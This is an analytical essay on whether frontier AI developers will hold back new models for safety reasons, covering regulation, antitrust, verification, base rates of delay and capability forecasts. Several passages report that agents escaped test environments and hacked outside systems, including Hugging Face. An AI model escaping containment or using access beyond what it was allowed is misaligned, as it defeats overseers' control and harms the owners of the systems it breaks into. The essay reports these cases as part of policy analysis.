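The EU has the clearest powers. The Commission can evaluate a model, ask its provider to reduce a serious risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. In the earlier invented example, a new model earned an extra $200 million a week, so that fine would equal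 seven and a half weeks of gains. If the company expected the fine, a delay shorter than that would be worthwhile to avoid it.

However, developers don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so a model could be on sale for some time before an investigation ended. An order would cover only the EU, and the company could keep selling the model elsewhere. Europeans would have to wait, but the order wouldn't set back the worldwide public frontier.

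On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Article 2 does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If those lawyers are right, the EU can delay a release but has little power over the training and testing during which the 2026 incidents happened.

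California's law applies most fully to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can't block a model for being dangerous, but it can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. A developer could therefore be fined for releasing a model that its framework required it to hold back.

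The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than an hour of the extra sales in the same example. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The law is therefore more likely to delay a model by exposing a problem than by making the release too expensive. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that measures from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts also emphasize published frameworks.

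The US government has already gone further without a dedicated law. In June, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to the model, citing national security, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique that worried the government wasn't dangerous, that rival models could do the same, and that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. The model's successor, Fable 5.1, was on sale by September.

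A government willing to act like this can interrupt any release, including the next one. But developers can't plan for it because they don't know what would trigger an order or what evidence would lift it. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, describes the existing powers as potentially legally questionable because they weren't designed for frontier AI and give the company no due process. It calls for Congress to replace them as soon as possible.

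### Bills before Congress

The main candidate for a law that could lengthen delays is the FRONTIER Act. The initials stand for risk oversight, national transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors from both parties. It contains the frontier oversight parts of their larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. Trahan has said that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos helped persuade her to support the larger draft.

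The sponsors needed only seven weeks to turn the draft into a bill, but passing it is harder. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes US legislation as largely stalled. Bills that haven't passed when the current session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders want a law on AI. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

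New federal rules are therefore very unlikely to delay a point release in early 2027. They could affect the second of the next two major generations. If developers keep to their recent pace, that generation would arrive in the second half of 2028, when Trump will still be president.

A federal law might also shorten delays by overriding stricter state rules. Mowshowitz described the draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it would be better than no bill at all, given how much state law it would have replaced.

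Liccardo, a Democratic member of the House, proposes to reward caution instead. Under his bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would define the industry's best practices for each kind of risk and raise the standard as practices improved. Models that met the standard for a risk would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. A developer might delay a model to qualify. But once the model qualified, the developer would no longer face state lawsuits over that risk, so it would have one less reason for caution.

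### Would competition law allow an agreement?

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to hold back better products could violate the Act, and good intentions aren't a complete defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

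Developers could reduce the legal risk by making separate commitments. Kaplan says laboratories could adopt Pachocki's limits individually. A court might still find that the companies had secretly coordinated their commitments. Agreements on safety standards are more likely to survive a legal challenge than agreements on release dates, because courts can weigh a standard's benefits against the competition it prevents. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

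Legislation would solve most of this problem. If Congress set the limit, or exempted safety agreements from competition law, developers could wait together without fear of an antitrust lawsuit. The White House Accord gives them political support for meeting but doesn't exempt their agreements.

### Who would check?

To enforce a limit on perplexity, someone would need to verify the score, the text used to measure it, and whether the developer had a better model it hadn't declared. Embedded evaluators could check all three if they saw every large training run. Without that access, a developer could claim to have stopped at the limit while secretly training a model past it.

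Laws face the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing the plan for federal legislation that OpenAI published in June, argues that the duties in the plan must be introduced in sequence because they have prerequisites the plan doesn't state. For example, a government can't require comparable reports on severe risks until there are agreed ways of measuring them. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI to lead this work. Building that capacity could take longer than passing the law, and if the rules take effect before CAISI is ready, developers will be left to interpret their own results.

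Governments could instead limit the computing power used for training, and track AI chips to enforce the limit. Chips are physical objects, so counting them is easier than measuring a model's abilities. But Tenobrus's objection applies again, because a more efficient developer could build a stronger model without exceeding the limit.

### Developers outside the agreement

Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but not the Paris Call, so developers can't assume that all their US rivals would accept a stricter limit. As in the race model, a company that doesn't sign matters most if it is close behind the leader.

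An agreement with China would be harder to reach. Trump rejected calls to work with it on AI safety at about the time he announced the White House Accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But a recent summit with President Xi Jinping had made some progress, including a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two countries could use the hotline to warn each other about accidents, but it doesn't commit either to a limit.

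Open-weight models are a further problem, because users can keep training them after the developer has stopped, perhaps past a limit the developer respected.

American developers could still agree to wait without China, because they are ahead. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, the Americans could stop for several months before losing first place, and export controls might give them longer. A pause of several months would be much longer than any delay in 2026, but if the limit depends on a research problem that takes years to solve, the United States would probably need China to stop as well.

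### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Some critics think leading companies ask for regulation because it would help them. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that sceptics see Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy to attract regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing towards it. Audits and safety reports cost a large company a small share of its revenue but could be a serious burden for a new one.

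Supporters reply that the rules can exempt small companies, as California does with its revenue threshold. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued against burdening developers that aren't at the frontier. Such exemptions protect most startups, but one that grew quickly enough to challenge the leaders would have to meet the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

A shared limit on capability, unlike a paperwork requirement, would initially hurt the leading developers most, because they would reach it first and have to stop while others caught up. It could protect them later if the conditions for going further were so expensive that only they could meet them.

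The choice of measure would also favor some companies over others. Under a simple limit on loss per token, Anthropic would have to stop earlier than OpenAI even if their models were equally good, while a limit on ability after RL would restrict a company whose strength is RL. Each company therefore has a reason to prefer a measure that suits its own models. This is a good reason to let someone other than the developers choose the limit, though it doesn't make Kaplan's criticism wrong, since his main examples are all OpenAI models.

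## How well can anyone forecast the next two generations?

OpenAI and Anthropic will probably make their next few release decisions before any shared limit or federal law binds them. Forecasting those decisions requires a question precise enough that people would agree on the answer afterwards. One candidate is "Will at least one of the next two flagship models from developer X reach general release four or more weeks after its planned date, for a stated safety reason?" A flagship model here means the strongest one a developer sells or intends to sell.

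### Making the question scoreable

Even this wording would have been hard to apply in 2026, because GPT-6 Astra had no public release date to miss and GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled. Taken literally, the question would leave out that cancellation, the most drastic decision of the year. A better version would count cancellations and, when there was no public date, accept the developer's own statement of how long it waited.

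Whether a forecast of delay proves correct also depends on which stage of development it covers. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model. The CNN report *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) mentioned both a pretraining delay and paused launches. A forecast of a training delay would have been correct, but a forecast of a late release would still be unresolved, and might remain so because Anthropic has not published a release date.

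People also need to agree on whose explanation for a delay counts. A developer's public statement is easy to check, but the developer may keep quiet about a safety problem or cite safety when the real cause is a shortage of chips. Press reports cover more cases but can describe the same event differently. The day after OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1, *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), in the newsletter A Moveable Feed, reported that the company had chosen not to proceed "at least for now", which sounds more like a postponement than a cancellation.

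The table gives a scoreable version of each of the three questions about delay, using OpenAI as the example company.

| Question | Scoreable version | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model late? | By 31 May 2027, OpenAI says that it cancelled a flagship model, or delayed its general release by at least four weeks, for safety or security reasons | OpenAI's public statements |
| Does the company fall behind? | On 31 May 2027, OpenAI's best public model is at least five points below the best rival model | Epoch's index |
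| Does the public frontier slow down? | On 9 November 2027, the best public model scores below 188 | Epoch's index |

At OpenAI's recent pace, there is time for two point releases by the end of May. To cover two major generations, the first two questions would have to stay open until autumn 2028. The five-point gap is slightly larger than the combined error of two scores, if each is uncertain by about three points. The figure of 188 is Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 plus one year of progress at the earlier trend of 14 points a year. A lower score would mean that progress had slowed, but the cause might not be safety.

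### A base rate from nine releases

A simple forecast starts with how often something has happened before. The next table lists the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since April 2026, counting Gemini 4 as one release.

| Developer | Model | General release in 2026 | Delay on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | None known |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None known |
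| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, due in October | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | None known |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, counting the restriction on Mythos |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | None known |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | None known |
| Google | Gemini 4 | By early December | None known |

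Safety concerns delayed or stopped three of the nine, so the chance for a single release, p, is 1/3. If each release is independent of the one before, the chance that two in a row are both on time is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The chance of at least one delay is

1 − (1 − p)² = 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%

The answer changes a great deal with the definitions.

| What counts | Delayed | Chance of at least one delay in two releases |
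|---|---|---|
| Any safety delay, all nine models | 3 of 9 | 56% |
| The same, without the doubtful case of Fable 5 | 2 of 9 | 40% |
| Only delays against a known planned date, including cancellations | 1 of 9 | 21% |
| Any safety delay, point releases only | 1 of 6 | 31% |
| Any safety delay, major generations only | 2 of 3 | 89% |

The gap between the last two rows makes sense, because a point release can usually reuse the previous model's safeguards. But the 89% is based on three models, and one different decision would have changed it to 56% or 100%.

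Nine models is also a small sample. With three delays in nine releases, a standard 95% interval for p runs from about 7% to 70%, so the chance of at least one delay in two releases could be anywhere from 14% to 91%. Starting the count in April biases the estimate upward, because it includes a delay almost immediately, when Anthropic restricted Mythos that month. The count also leaves out any delays that developers kept private, which biases the estimate downward.

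#### When one delay affects the next

Successive releases are not independent, either. Whatever the connection between them, the chance of at least one delay is 2p minus the chance that both models are late. This gives a range of answers for the same p of 1/3:

- If a delay always leads to repairs that get the next model out on time, both are never late, and the chance of at least one delay rises to 67%. OpenAI's autumn looked a little like this, since GPT-6.2 followed the cancelled GPT-6.1 without a known delay.
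- If a developer goes through good and bad periods, delays cluster. Suppose that half the time it has no problems, and the other half each release has a two-in-three chance of being late. The chance of at least one delay falls to 44%, but the chance that both are late doubles from 11% to 22%.

Counting more developers raises the chance that at least one is late. If each release has a 1/3 chance of delay, independent of the others, there is an 80% chance that OpenAI or Anthropic delays at least one of its next two models. The chance that both companies delay their very next model matters more for the public frontier, and it is only 11%.

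#### News that overrides the count

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is better evidence about its next model than a base rate. If the release slips by the same amount, the model will be more than four weeks late for a stated safety reason. Anthropic could make up some of the time later, but without a planned release date, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it did.

### Forecasts of ability

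Forecasters have put much more effort into predicting how capable AI will become than when developers will hold it back. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of capability forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
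| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
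| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have forecast progress quite well.

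Todd explains two of his mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

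Not every forecast was too low. Todd's own median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high, and he was right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, using more data.

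A developer that underestimates its next model will probably have its safeguards ready too late, as OpenAI did with Astra. If forecasters keep underestimating models' abilities, they may also underestimate safety delays.

#### A forecast with a condition

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts several times a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident.

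Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, meaning roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35–65%.

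Their main evidence was a METR study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's internal index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions were, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. That fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

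In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. The group then tried several ways of projecting a date for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Projected date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
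| Projection of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Projection of how much faster staff say AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods predicts whether developers will wait. The group's headline forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a forecast of what will actually happen must also account for the chance and effect of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. All three inputs are invented, and the chance of a slowdown would be the hardest to estimate.

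*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's study. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics.

### Bets on a pause

The forecasts that Todd scored cover ability, use and revenue, not decisions to delay. But on 10 October 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

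Amodei later said Anthropic's delay ran from November to January, which would mean it started just after the traders' deadline. It may not have fitted the question anyway, since postponing a training run is different from stopping one in progress. The traders may have noticed something real about Anthropic but been wrong about the date or the form. One price can't show whether such markets are reliable. That would take many similar questions, to check whether events priced at 40% happen about 40% of the time.

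AI could supply some of the missing forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions about future events. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, while an AI forecaster can take on any question someone writes, including one about a particular model's release. Alexander is less sure how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Many of the useful questions about delays are conditional, such as how much another escape from a test environment would raise the chance that OpenAI stops training again.

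### Why decisions are harder to forecast than trends

A capability trend combines the work of thousands of people on many models, so a single surprise has little effect on it. But a delay can depend on a few executives in one meeting, who could use the same test scores to justify either releasing a model or holding it back.

One incident can also change what those executives are willing to do. Mowshowitz describes an example from OpenAI in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. For months the company had trained models that could all reach what amounted to a shared message board, and it found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face during a security test. Nobody outside OpenAI, and apparently nobody inside it, could have included the problem in a June forecast, yet it made many people more worried about how closely developers supervise their models.

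Outsiders usually learn about unreleased models late. METR dates the start of Anthropic's speedup to October 2025 but published its estimate on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic had allowed it inside the company. Even then, the public version left out the specific evidence for one of its main conclusions, that faster growth in training compute could not explain the speedup. Forecasts of Anthropic's next release based only on public models therefore rely on old information.

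#### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can affect what developers do. The AI Futures Project published its November dates together with a call for an industry-wide pause. If developers paused, the superhuman researcher might not arrive in 2027, but that wouldn't make the forecast wrong, because the condition it depended on would not have been met.

Share prices work in a similar way, because investors' reactions could discourage a company from waiting. 24/7 Wall St. told investors that a 40% chance of a training pause was "far too high" to ignore, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. In the first test, however, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced its delay, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That is about $100 billion at the value set by the November share offering.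 Other news may have contributed, including rumours that weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in breaking encryption. Still, the rise gives executives less reason to expect investors to punish a delay, which makes another delay somewhat more likely.

#### When AI speeds up both sides

AI-assisted research could shorten delays or lengthen them. In a hypothetical example, a new generation takes 50 weeks to build and the safety work, done at the same time, takes 54 weeks, so the release is four weeks late. If AI doubles the speed of both, they take 25 and 27 weeks, and the delay falls to two weeks. If AI doubles the speed of building but makes safety work only 1.5 times as fast, they take 25 and 36 weeks, and the delay grows to 11 weeks.

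Some safety work is hard to speed up because it depends on people reading, interviewing and deciding. METR's 11-week study took slightly longer than the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If models keep coming out at that pace or faster, outside reviewers will have to either review each one less thoroughly or delay it.

Fixed waiting periods are easier to forecast, though their effects can be surprising. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of such waits. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying postponed it by 37. The total delay is longer than one wait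 because several models are each held back, but shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

### Three scenarios and their early signs

These scenarios can follow one another. A delay of weeks may turn into one of months, and a bad enough incident during either delay could lead governments to intervene.

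#### Delays of a few weeks

The most likely kind of delay for the next two point releases is one in which a developer finds a particular weakness, fixes it and then releases the model, while its rivals carry on. Most of the safety delays of 2026 were like this. The model is late and the company may lose its lead, but the public frontier hardly changes.

The early signs are specific and usually public:

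- A developer announces that it can't rule out a new level of dangerous ability.
- It gives a model to selected organisations first and says when everyone else will get it.
- It pauses some training and names the repair it needs to make before it restarts.

If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, the delay will have stayed at about six weeks.

#### Several months at one developer

None of the nine releases was three months late, but a delay that long is still possible. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for small samples, estimates the chance by adding two imaginary releases to the count, one that late and one not. That gives a 1 in 11 chance of such a delay for a single release, and about 17% for at least one of two. These figures may be too low for a major generation, because problems that take months to solve are more likely there.

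Such a delay would probably start out short. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's condition for extending the current delay, that Anthropic is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". An extension without a new end date would be a strong sign of a longer delay. So would a fault that the developer can describe but not explain, or a model it can no longer monitor well enough to trust.

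Nolan reports that in recent months Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the teams that run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. With fewer people building models, Anthropic could release later generations more slowly even if pretraining resumes on time. But the people who moved may shorten the next safety delay, so the overall effect is uncertain.

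A company might also pause training on purpose to see whether others follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version in which one frontier developer stops its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and defines the pause to suit its own teams. It would move people to alignment and products rather than lay them off, and would resume training if its rivals did not pause. Irving doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause only if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence of what their rivals were doing. The clearest sign of a pause like the one he describes would be an announcement that restarting depends on what rivals do.

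If one developer waits several months, it will probably lose first place. Leads have mostly lasted weeks, so other companies would keep advancing the public frontier.

#### A coordinated or legally imposed halt

Only a halt by the leading developers together would reliably slow the public frontier. This has never happened, so there is no useful base rate. The nearest case is the US government's order to cut off Claude Fable 5 in June, which affected one company's model after release. A halt before the next two point releases is very unlikely unless there is a disaster, but two major generations would allow time for politics to change.

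Support for having the option is growing. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, and OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman have added supporting comments. Lifland and his colleagues want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, without waiting for the tools that the signatories want, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations would follow. If those failed and China kept racing, they would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

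Amodei still rejects a complete pause, so Anthropic is more likely to support a limit on the speed of AI development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also thinks that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. If Congress agreed, a state could impose a stricter limit before the federal government did.

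The most informative signs that a halt is coming would be practical steps. Developers would name a number at which they will all stop, an outside body to check it and a penalty for exceeding it. Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call, would sign it. Evaluators would get access to large training runs at every company involved, and American and Chinese officials would begin to discuss limits as well as accidents. Congress would have a bill that lets an agency stop a training run, with enough votes to override a veto. Protests like the one outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading are weaker signs, because people can demand a halt long before anyone has agreed on its terms.
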